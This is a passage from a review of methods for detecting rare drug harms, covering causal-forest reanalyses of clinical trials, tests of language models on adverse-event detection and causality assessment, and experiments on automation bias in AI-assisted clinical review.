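|---|---|---|
| Baum's team | HbA1c below 6.8% and poor self-rated health | Everybody else |
| Bancks and colleagues | The fifth with the highest HbA1c (hazard ratio 1.27) | The two fifths with the lowest HbA1c (0.68 and 0.80) |
| Davis and colleagues | No difference between patients found | No difference between patients found |
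| Komura and colleagues | Patients with a previous heart attack, but the interval includes zero | No cardiovascular disease and HbA1c below 7% |

Baum's result and that of Bancks and colleagues are partly compatible, because people with a low HbA1c could benefit on average even if a minority with poor self-rated health did not. The results conflict more at higher HbA1c levels. Baum's team put everyone with an HbA1c of 6.8% or more among those helped, whereas Bancks and colleagues found no clear benefit above that level and harm above 8.7%. A doctor who relied on one analysis would recommend the programme to some patients for whom the other found harm.

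The harm at high HbA1c is also uncertain. In that fifth of the participants, those on the programme had more heart attacks and strokes but fewer deaths, both from cardiovascular causes and overall. Bancks and colleagues suggest that doctors may have watched the participants on the programme more closely and detected milder events. That could account for some of the extra angina and heart attacks, and the hazard ratio of 1.27 would then overstate the programme's harm.

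Davis and colleagues challenge the finding by Baum's team most directly, because they applied the same kind of method to the same trial. They found that the programme's effects on weight and blood sugar differed between patients in the first year, but they found no such difference in cardiovascular outcomes at the end of the trial. Their abstract gives too little detail to explain the disagreement, but a robust finding should not depend on how an analyst sets up the forest.

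Komura and colleagues say that patients with a previous heart attack suffered detrimental effects. They estimate that the risk of an event rose by 9.75 percentage points in this group, but the 95% interval runs from a decrease of 1.5 points to an increase of 21. The group had only 281 patients. The investigators also used every patient in the study to build the model, leaving none for a separate test.

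These analyses agree mainly that people with fairly low blood sugar and no cardiovascular disease do well on the programme. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate trials would be, because they all used the same participants and an unusual run of events in the trial would affect every reanalysis. Confirming that a group is harmed would take another trial with similar patients and a similar programme.

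### Searches in other trials

Scarpa, Baum and colleagues applied their procedure to SPRINT, a trial of 9,361 people in which aiming for a lower blood pressure prevented cardiovascular events on average. The 1,000 trees produced 5,250 leaves, or patient subgroups, and the lower target appeared harmful in 339 of them. Only one group, smokers with a starting systolic blood pressure above 144 mm Hg, passed the tests in the other half of the data.

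In that group, 12 of 110 patients on intensive treatment had an event, compared with 6 of 126 on standard treatment. The hazard ratio was 10.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 86.1, but the raw risks differ by a factor of only 2.3. The analysis compared patients only within the same clinic, which probably contributed to this gap, since 18 events spread over as many as 102 clinics leave few useful comparisons. Acute kidney injury was also more common with intensive treatment (11 cases against 4), which makes harm more plausible. The investigators call the analysis hypothesis-generating, which seems right given so few events.

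A subgroup finding is more convincing if it also appears in a second trial. In *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events*, Edward, Josey and colleagues (2022) combined 12,042 patients from ACCORD and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial, two trials of intensive blood sugar control. They used a causal forest to identify eight groups. One group of fairly young, healthy patients had significantly fewer cardiovascular events with intensive treatment in each trial.

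The evidence of harm was less consistent. In two groups, intensive treatment raised the risk by 3.1 percentage points in the combined data, but neither increase was significant in both trials. For one of these groups, the increase was 3.2 points in ACCORD and 2.6 in the smaller veterans' trial, where the interval ran from −6.9 to 12.2 and so was compatible with harm, no effect, or benefit. Even the successful result is not fully independent, because data from both trials helped define the groups.

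Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*. They applied 17 methods, including causal forests, to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. They trained the models on two thirds of a trial's patients and tested them on the rest, repeating this with many random splits. They also trained models on one trial and tested them on the other.

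None of the 17 methods passed reliably. In the training data, patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it and those predicted to benefit did better, but this pattern disappeared in the test data. More complex models, including causal forests, separated the two groups more sharply in training but did no better on new patients. The methods failed even within a single trial, so differences between Chinese patients and those in the other trial can't be the main reason.

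Aspirin may have much the same effect on nearly all stroke patients, in which case a good method should have shown little variation. Instead, the models' estimates showed aspirin helping some patients and harming others. An analyst who saw only those estimates could easily have mistaken them for real differences between patients.

Small trials can instead miss real variation. *Causal Forests in Practice* applied a causal forest to a 263-person trial of food subsidies and found no significant variation in the effect on diet. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that the effect doesn't vary.

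A causal forest is also limited to what the investigators measured. According to *Intensive lifestyle intervention in type 2 diabetes*, intensive control of blood sugar in ACCORD reduced coronary artery disease only in people with one inherited form of haptoglobin, a blood protein. Age, weight and ordinary laboratory results could not show whether the same form mattered in Look AHEAD, so researchers had to test 4,542 blood samples. About 35% of the participants had it, but it made no detectable difference to the effect of the programme.

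Rare harms are even harder to detect, because the software needs events to compare within each leaf. Although the main outcome affected about 16% of participants in Look AHEAD and 6% in SPRINT, the harmed groups were still uncertain. In most trials like the hypothetical liver drug trial, a causal forest would have no cases from the harmed group to learn from.

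## Controlled tests of language models on safety review tasks

Language models can read notes, reports and articles, which often contain details missing from the tables that causal forests are limited to. In controlled tests, the models usually find most of the reactions that testers ask about, but they also raise many false alarms. There is much less evidence on rare harms, because the rarest category in a test often contains ten or fewer true cases. There is almost no evidence on differences between patient groups.

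### Immune reactions in hospital notes

Most of the tests on hospital notes concern immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The drugs sometimes cause it to attack healthy organs too, which can inflame the bowel (colitis), liver (hepatitis), lungs (pneumonitis) or heart muscle (myocarditis). Doctors usually describe these reactions in their notes, but diagnosis codes miss many of them.

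In *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2024), a team at Massachusetts General Hospital ran Mistral OpenOrca, a small open model, on 7,555 hospital admissions that reviewers also judged one by one. Each of four immune-related reactions occurred in between 0.7% and 2.0% of admissions, for about 350 true cases in all. On average, the model found 94.7% of the true cases and correctly cleared 93.7% of the other admissions. Searching by diagnosis codes found only 68.7% of the true cases, with about as many false alarms. Only about 15% of the admissions the model flagged were true cases, because the average reaction occurred in little more than 1% of admissions. Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025) cite these results in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review of 19 studies.

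Even at that precision, the model could save reviewers most of their reading time. For a typical reaction, it would flag about 550 admissions, including about 80 true cases, and miss about five other true cases. At 15 minutes per chart, a doctor would need about 140 hours to read the flagged charts, compared with nearly 1,900 hours to read all of them. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been real cases. The ASCO Post quotes the senior investigator, Kerry Reynolds, as saying that the model identified cases that manual review had missed.

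In an earlier conference abstract, *Detection of immune-related adverse events among hospitalized patients using large language models*, the same team (Sun, Heemelaar and colleagues) gives separate results for three reactions among 5,677 patients. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Reaction | True cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colitis | 132 | 91.7% | 90.0% | 18% |
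| Hepatitis | 57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 12% |
| Pneumonitis | 47 | 97.9% | 94.6% | 13% |

The model was most sensitive to pneumonitis, the rarest of the three, missing one of 47 cases. Rarity alone therefore did not stop the model from detecting it. All these patients were ill enough to be in hospital, where doctors tend to describe a serious reaction at length and call it by its usual name.

Other tests on uncommon events in hospital records have also found high sensitivity and low precision. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (2025) tested open models on finding pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Its percentages imply 40 true cases among roughly 11,000 records. Sensitivity ranged from 87.5% to 100% and precision from about 9% to 17%. One version of Llama 3 found all 40 cases and raised about 410 false alarms. When the investigators also gave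 it the discharge information, it raised half as many false alarms but missed five of the 40 cases.

### How the scoring can hide the rare reactions

*irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o detected immune-related adverse events in 442 patients who had taken checkpoint inhibitors. The most common events were pneumonitis (64 patients) and colitis (56). Overall sensitivity was 57% at Vanderbilt University's hospital, 86% at the University of California, San Francisco, and 92% in reports from Roche's clinical trials. Precision was only about 41% in all three datasets.

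The way the investigators combined the notes probably contributed to the low sensitivity at Vanderbilt. Patients there had an average of 264 notes each, so a few false flags per patient were almost inevitable. The investigators therefore counted a reaction only if the model flagged it in a minimum number of notes. They chose the minimum that gave the best F1 score across all reactions combined, which was 18 notes for GPT-4o. The system would miss a brief reaction that doctors mentioned in only five notes, even if GPT-4o read all five correctly.

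The models achieved a perfect F1 score for several rare reactions, including Stevens-Johnson syndrome and Guillain-Barré syndrome, but such a score can come from a single patient. At Vanderbilt, only one patient had a blood reaction and only one had a heart reaction. A model that finds the only true case scores 1.0 with no false alarms and 0.67 with one. GPT-4o received these scores for the two categories. Bejan and colleagues rightly advise caution about their results for rare reactions.

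The researchers also read 261 notes in which a model's warning had been counted as a false alarm. In 71%, the patient had the condition, but the note gave another cause or none. In 8%, the model was right and the human annotators had missed the reaction.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a more elaborate system on GPT-4.1-mini. It ran the detection step three times and used another call to the model to resolve any disagreement between the runs. On 263 notes, the average F1 score was 0.92, compared with 0.78 for a single run. The score was highest for hepatitis and pneumonitis (0.96) and lowest for myocarditis (0.86). The main text does not include the number of notes describing each reaction.

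Even 0.86 probably overstates how well the system detects the reaction. Each F1 score is the average of two scores, one for notes that describe the reaction and one for notes that do not. A high score on the second kind is much easier to get when the reaction is rare. For example, if the system scored 0.98 on notes without myocarditis, it scored only 0.74 on notes with it.

The severity scores can also be inflated, because the investigators gave the system a perfect 1.0 for any severity grade that had no examples in the test. The system graded each reaction from 0 (none) to 5 (fatal), and the reported score is the average over all six grades. Suppose no note described a grade 4 or 5 reaction, the most dangerous kinds. The system would get full marks for both grades without being tested on them. If it averaged 0.5 on the other four, its reported score would be 0.67, close to the actual overall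 result of 0.66.

Gallifant and colleagues then ran the system for three months on 884 new notes without showing the results to clinical staff. The F1 score for severity, cause and certainty combined was 0.72 for current reactions and 0.79 for past ones. In the first test, which scored the three separately, each was above 0.9. Pneumonitis fell to last place, although it was the only reaction on which the investigators had refined their prompts. They attribute the decline to newer note templates and a wider range of patients. Both explanations are plausible and would apply to any hospital that adopted such a system after testing it on old notes.

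*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o detected skin reactions with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 88% in notes from 100 patients. Three open models did much worse. Llama 3.1, for example, found 55% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 37% of the others. The text doesn't give the number of true cases or GPT-4o's precision, but the human reviewers' scores in a second experiment imply that about 35% of those patients had a skin reaction. At that rate, GPT-4o's precision would be about 79%, but it would be far lower in a population where skin reactions are uncommon.

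*Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open models with 20 published algorithms that use insurance claims. The models' precision was about 14 percentage points higher than that of the best algorithm that did not require a specialist's code. But all 309 patients already had a diagnosis code for the disease, and two lung specialists decided which of them really had it. The comparison therefore measures how well a model rejects wrong codes, not how many uncoded patients with the disease it would find.

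All these tests covered reactions that the investigators had named in advance, so someone using this approach to find the cetirizine itch would have had to suspect it already. Bejan and colleagues gave the models a list, for each hospital, of reactions that had occurred there at least once. They also supplied synonyms, but the models still missed some cases of hepatitis because the list did not include phrases such as "liver inflammation". In the test by Gallifant and colleagues, a simple search for 779 keywords did about as well as some of the language models, which suggests that much of the task was recognising familiar words.

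### Screening the literature

Companies must also look for reports of harm in medical journals. *Assessing the performance of large language models in literature screening for pharmacovigilance* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at the FDA, using models that are now obsolete. The models had to pick out abstracts relevant to the safety of chlorine. On 200 abstracts, of which 40 were relevant, GPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 67%. It therefore flagged about 39 relevant abstracts and 53 irrelevant ones, a precision of about 42%. The test classified abstracts only as relevant or irrelevant, so it did not measure performance on any rare type of harm.

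On a smaller set with 20 relevant abstracts, GPT-4's sensitivity ranged from 60% to 95% across five prompts with different wording. In one prompt, replacing "toxicity" with "safety" and removing "gas" raised sensitivity from 60% to 80% and lowered specificity from 85% to 70%. This was much like lowering the threshold for marking an abstract relevant, but nobody could have predicted the size of the change by reading the two prompts.

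GPT-3.5 gave the same answer about 93% of the time when the investigators varied the worked examples in the prompt, but it misjudged some abstracts in all ten runs. An agency that checked only for consistency would have missed those errors.

In August 2026, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues reported a test at the drug company GSK in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*. An unnamed commercial model read 89 articles that a specialist had already assessed. It identified all 25 abstracts with a reportable adverse event, all 29 articles with a possible safety signal and all 7 with information about pregnancy, with no false positives. Its sensitivity and precision were therefore both 100%.

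The result is encouraging, but the samples are small. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model that finds 25 out of 25 could miss up to 11% of such abstracts in the long run. For the 7 articles on pregnancy, the limit is 35%. Glaser and colleagues suggest that companies could eventually stop having people read every article. A test with only seven such articles is a poor basis for that decision, especially since trials often exclude pregnant women and published case reports may be among the few sources of evidence about them. Nobody outside GSK can repeat the test without knowing which model it used.

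### Judging the cause

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, compared GPT-5.4, its smaller version and two Gemini 2.5 models with three experts. The experts classified 337 drug-event pairs from 55 FDA reports, and each model then classified the same pairs five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most often, in 80% of its answers. GPT-5.4's best result was 69%, only modestly better than the 61% that a program would have scored by always answering "unlikely".

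The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did in each category. One further pair was impossible to assess.

| Experts' judgement | Pairs | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92% | 70% |
| Probable | 87 | 79% | 80% |
| Possible | 39 | 28% | 31% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 91% | 89% |

Results were good for the rarest of these categories, "certain", with a sensitivity of 92% and a precision of 70%. A reaction usually qualifies only if it returned when the patient took the drug again, so the evidence is easy to recognise. The original sample contained no "certain" pairs, so the investigators added five from a year of FDA reports, only 0.4% of which recorded that a reaction had returned. The sensitivity is based on five answers for each of these pairs, 23 of which were correct. Precision would be lower in an ordinary sample, where such pairs are rarer.

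The poor result for "possible" matters more for discovering new harms. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 41% of the pairs that experts had rated "possible" as "unlikely". Early reports of an unknown reaction often fall into the "possible" category because they are incomplete and another cause could explain the reaction. None of the Dutch cetirizine reports scored higher than "possible" on the Naranjo scale.

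Ha and colleagues propose having models sort the cases first and sending those labeled "possible" to experts. But the model gave a different label to 72% of the pairs that the experts considered possible, so this process would not send those pairs to an expert.

Two other studies from 2026 used the Naranjo scale, which adds up the answers to ten questions and classifies the total as doubtful, possible, probable or definite. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had experts and GPT-5.2 assess the same 723 FDA reports. In a comparison on 100 of the reports, the model's final classification matched the experts' in 45%. The published percentages imply that the experts classified 65 of the 100 as possible and 35 as doubtful, so a program that always answered "possible" would have matched them in 65%.

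Missing dates caused some of the disagreement. The Naranjo scale awards points if the event came after the patient took the drug, and the experts gave none in 99% of cases because the report did not include the dates. GPT-5.2 often awarded the points anyway, inferring from the rest of the report that this order was plausible. It rated 31 of the 100 cases probable. The experts rated none probable or definite, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-5.2 would have recognised a strong case.

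Heckmann and colleagues then raised the agreement to 72% by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. No single temperature worked better than the others. The improvement came from searching, for each report, for the temperature whose results most closely matched the experts' answers. An agency could not do this with a new report, because it would need the right answer to choose the temperature. The 45% is therefore a better estimate of how the model would perform in practice.

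In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) divided causality assessment among four agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, including one that searched the literature and one that checked the drug's label. The final classification agreed with the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs.

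Several features of the test inflate that figure. Both the experts' and the system's scores were zero for every pair on five of the ten questions, because FDA reports almost never contain the relevant information. One report supplied 371 of the pairs. A person, apparently the same junior assessor who had drafted the experts' answers, also turned the agents' reasoning into scores.

The rarest category in the data was "probable", with ten pairs. The system put six of them in that category (60% sensitivity), but it also put 22 other pairs there, so its precision was about 21%. It downgraded 195 of the 685 "possible" pairs (28%) to "doubtful", much as Gemini 2.5 Flash had done on the other scale.

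The experts' answers are also uncertain. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which five senior specialists assessed 31 drug-event pairs and agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. The experts in the study by Ha and colleagues agreed much more, but only after discussing their differences in a trial round. When a model disagrees with experts about a "possible" case, the model may sometimes be right. The tests count every such disagreement as an error, so they probably understate the models' ability by an unknown amount.

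### Summaries of trials

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, summarize scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether each of the 4,900 summaries made a broader claim than the original. A typical change turns "the drug was well tolerated in this trial" into "the drug is well tolerated". This can make a summary wrong, because the new sentence seems to apply to everybody, including people the trial excluded.

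DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The ten models tested are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

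The study measured the breadth of scientific claims in general. It had no count of true harms, so it gives no sensitivity or precision for safety information, no result for a rarest category and no results by patient group. It is indirectly relevant to rare harms because qualifications such as "in adults under 65" or "over 12 weeks" show a safety reviewer which patients a trial did not cover.

A summary can also leave out a harm without overgeneralising. In the earlier example, two of the forty trial patients over 75 had a serious bleed. If the trial had 1,000 patients and nobody else bled, "Serious bleeding occurred in 0.2% of patients" would be an accurate summary, but it would omit the 5% rate in patients over 75. A reader who saw only that summary would have no reason to check the rate in older patients.

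In the GSK test, Glaser and colleagues checked whether each summary contained all the information relevant to safety. All 89 summaries of abstracts passed, as did 84 of the 89 summaries of full articles. The five failures came from complicated tables that the software could not extract properly. The 6% failure rate for full articles may be higher for trial reports, which matter most here, because they usually present adverse events, and any breakdown by age or sex, in tables.

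### Failures hidden inside one label

Hidden stratification is a related problem in medical imaging. It occurs when one label covers several kinds of case and the average score hides a model's poor performance on one of them. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon et al., 2020) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model was worse at detecting the condition in patients who still needed treatment. The original labels did not mention drains, so they could not reveal this difference.

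The tests on hospital notes could easily hide the same failure. Lu and colleagues gave all skin reactions a single label, although these range from mild rashes to blistering that can kill. If three of 50 patients with skin reactions had the blistering kind, a model could miss all three, find 41 of the other 47, and still have a sensitivity of 82%, the same as GPT-4o's.

Broad labels also tend to raise scores. When Bejan and colleagues grouped individual reactions by organ, the models' F1 scores at Vanderbilt rose from 0.46–0.48 to 0.56–0.59. In the lung category, a model that reported wheezing in a patient who actually had pneumonitis received full credit. That may be acceptable for counting patients with lung trouble, but not for deciding whether to stop a patient's drug.

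Separate labels solve the problem only for subtypes that somebody has thought of. To find others, a clinician can read the missed cases and look for something they have in common, as long as the test contains enough misses to show a pattern. In the conference abstract by Sun and colleagues, the model missed only one case of pneumonitis and about four of hepatitis, which leaves very little to study.

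### Patient groups

Six of the papers above describe tests of models on notes or reports about individual patients in enough detail to show how the investigators broke down the results: Gallifant and colleagues, Bejan and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, Ha and colleagues, Lopez and colleagues, and Heckmann and colleagues. None of the six gives a model's score by age, sex or ancestry in its main text. Lu and colleagues also give no score for a rare category because they used a single label, and Heckmann and colleagues give none because their comparison contained no probable or definite cases. The two abstracts from the Massachusetts General team give results by type of reaction but not by patient group.

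Gallifant and colleagues state that they did not consider age and sex in the design of their study. Bejan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine fairness between groups and warn that a biased model could delay the recognition of harm in some of them. Their data would have allowed only a limited check, since 95 of the 100 patients at Vanderbilt were White, three were Black, one was Asian and one was Hispanic. Of the 55 reports that Ha and colleagues used, two were about patients under 18. Scores for groups this small would have meant almost nothing, so measuring performance in them would require larger tests or tests that deliberately include more such patients.

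Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible*, avoided the shortage of patients by adding invented social details to 1,000 FDA reports about adults with cancer. They added one of 25 details at a time, such as homelessness, private insurance or a university degree, and kept the age, sex, weight, drug, disease and adverse event unchanged. They then asked GPT-4o and a small medical version of Llama 3 whether the event would happen. Because the 25 versions of each patient were clinically identical, any consistent difference in a model's answers across them must come from the added detail.

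The differences were large. When prompted to act as a general practitioner, GPT-4o predicted the event for 76.3% of patients if they were homeless and 51.8% if they owned their home. The medical model, answering as a patient, predicted it for 73.8% of people who had not finished high school and 43.4% of those with a postgraduate degree. Some of the models' explanations mentioned the social detail. In one from GPT-4o, retirement lowered the risk because it removed the stress of work.

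Liu and colleagues call these percentages accuracy and conclude that the models were more accurate for disadvantaged people. This is misleading because the event had occurred in all 1,000 reports, so a model that always predicted harm would have scored 100%. The percentages show that the models predicted harm more often for poorer patients, but not that they were better at identifying which of those patients would be harmed. Because the test included no patients who escaped the event, it could not measure specificity, and precision would be 100% whatever the model did. The study also reports no results for rare events or real patient groups.

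The prompt probably exaggerated the effect. It said that the answer without any social detail was "yes", then instructed the model to reconsider given the new detail. That wording could reasonably be read as a hint that the detail mattered. Some of the details may also be relevant, since homelessness could affect the risk of an overdose, though it is unlikely to affect the risk of hair loss from chemotherapy.

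Other differences look more like sensitivity to wording than prejudice. GPT-4o, again acting as a general practitioner, predicted the event for 69.3% of Christians, 69.8% of Jewish patients and 67.8% of atheists, but only 55.7% of people described simply as "religious". No obvious stereotype would produce this pattern. A fairer experiment would describe the patient's circumstances without asking the model to use them, include patients who did not have the event, and run each report several times without any added detail to measure how much the answers vary on their own.

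The experiment also tests only whether a model changes its answer because of details that should rarely matter. To detect harms confined to a few patients, a reviewer also has to respond to relevant details, such as the age of a boy with chest pain after a vaccine. The same method could test this by changing a patient's age or sex in cases where the risk is known to depend on it.

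## Experiments on people who review with AI assistance

Most proposals for AI in drug safety review leave the final judgement to a person. Ha and colleagues, for example, propose that models sort the cases and experts judge the doubtful ones. Part of the person's job is to catch the model's mistakes. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people can do this, mostly with medical images rather than safety reports. People working with AI often find more than people working alone, but they also tend to overlook cases the AI missed.

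### Rare targets

In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, untrained volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Kunar (2022) reports these figures in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* and gives the usual explanation for this "low-prevalence effect", which is that when targets are rare, people give up on each picture sooner and want stronger evidence before they say a target is there. Boredom may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded, in the words of their title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering".

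Professional training does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the session (27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

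Signal detection theory can separate greater caution from poorer searching. It measures how well a reader tells cancers from healthy cases:

d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of healthy cases flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In the session, d′ was z(88%) − z(27%), or about 1.8. In the clinic, it was z(70%) − z(20%), or about 1.4. If the radiologists had only become more cautious, d′ would have stayed at 1.8, and their miss rate would have been about 17% when false alarms fell to 20%. Their actual miss rate was 30%, which suggests that they also searched less well.

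This is a rough calculation from 100 cases, and the two settings differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which prevalence did not change radiologists' AUC, which is consistent with prevalence changing only how cautious they are.

The same pattern appears in people who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

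How often each kind of target appears also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport security game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. But if the effect carries over to reviewing patient harms, an assessor who sees drug-related liver injury every week could still be poor at noticing an unusual form that affects only a few patients.

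### Wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

Most of the experiments concern wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The experimenters showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.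 The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the investigators deliberately put errors in the advice on three patients. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

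The average probably understates the damage in the cases with wrong advice. Only three of the six cases included it, so if the whole loss fell on those three, it averaged about 28 points across them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some physicians never saw the errors.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14 points could come from the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another experiment that did include this comparison. Among 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

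### Omissions

A reviewer can examine a false alarm and reject it, but a missed case leaves nothing on the screen to question.

Kunar's experiments included both kinds of mistake. Students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20, and left 20 unmarked. The students missed the most cancers when there was no mark. Misplaced marks also led them to miss cancers, but less often, perhaps because any mark suggested that something was there.

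Trained readers also failed to catch many omissions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either AI or a colleague. The table combines the results for both kinds of first reader.

| First reader's mistake | Number | Second reader put it right |
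|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |

The gap between 38% and 49% could be due to chance, and cancers that one reader has missed are likely to be hard for the next to find. Still, the second readers looked at every image and missed more than 60% of the cancers that the first reader had missed. They would have found none of these cancers if they had seen only the images the first reader flagged.

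People may accept an AI's false alarm even though it is visible. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers accepted 70% of the AI's misses and a similar share of its false alarms. The exact share of false alarms is unclear because the published percentages add up to more than 100. Yet the readers' average AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.90 with AI, because the AI was right in 88% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would see a large improvement and might not realise that its staff were repeating most of the AI's misses.

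By contrast, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of second readers overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a colleague. The difference came mainly from rejecting false alarms. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested AI on children with brittle bone disease, a rare patient group. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times, and they were right 76 times, including on 52 fractures that the AI had missed. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out any AI mistakes that most of the radiologists accepted. Fractures are also common in these children, so the radiologists had good reason to keep looking for them.

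### When AI helps people find more

The strongest evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

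Standard screening had a sensitivity of 73.8%. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates. The result was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Tests of language models on safety reports mostly lack this kind of subgroup check.

The investigators also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds in women whose scan had seemed clear. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer presents this as a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 women, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial provides stronger evidence that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, even though it took less of the radiologists' time.

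*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) examined what happens when AI joins two radiologists instead of replacing one. The radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI found ten more. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have missed four or five of the 115. Using all three readers meant recalling 838 women for further tests, compared with 704 if the AI had replaced a radiologist.

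*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassurance about language models in ordinary practice. It reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of those who didn't. Copying the chatbot's assessments should have made the notes differ more, so this is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors noticed what the chatbot had left out.

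### Designs that reduce misses

In independent double reading, a person and a model each review every case without first seeing the other's answer. The invented reviewer described earlier finds 80% of true cases overall but only 10% of those in patients over 75. Suppose a human reader finds 70% of cases in every age group.

| Arrangement | All patients | Patients over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reads only what the model flags | 56% | 7% |
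| Both read everything, and either can flag a case | 94% | 73% |

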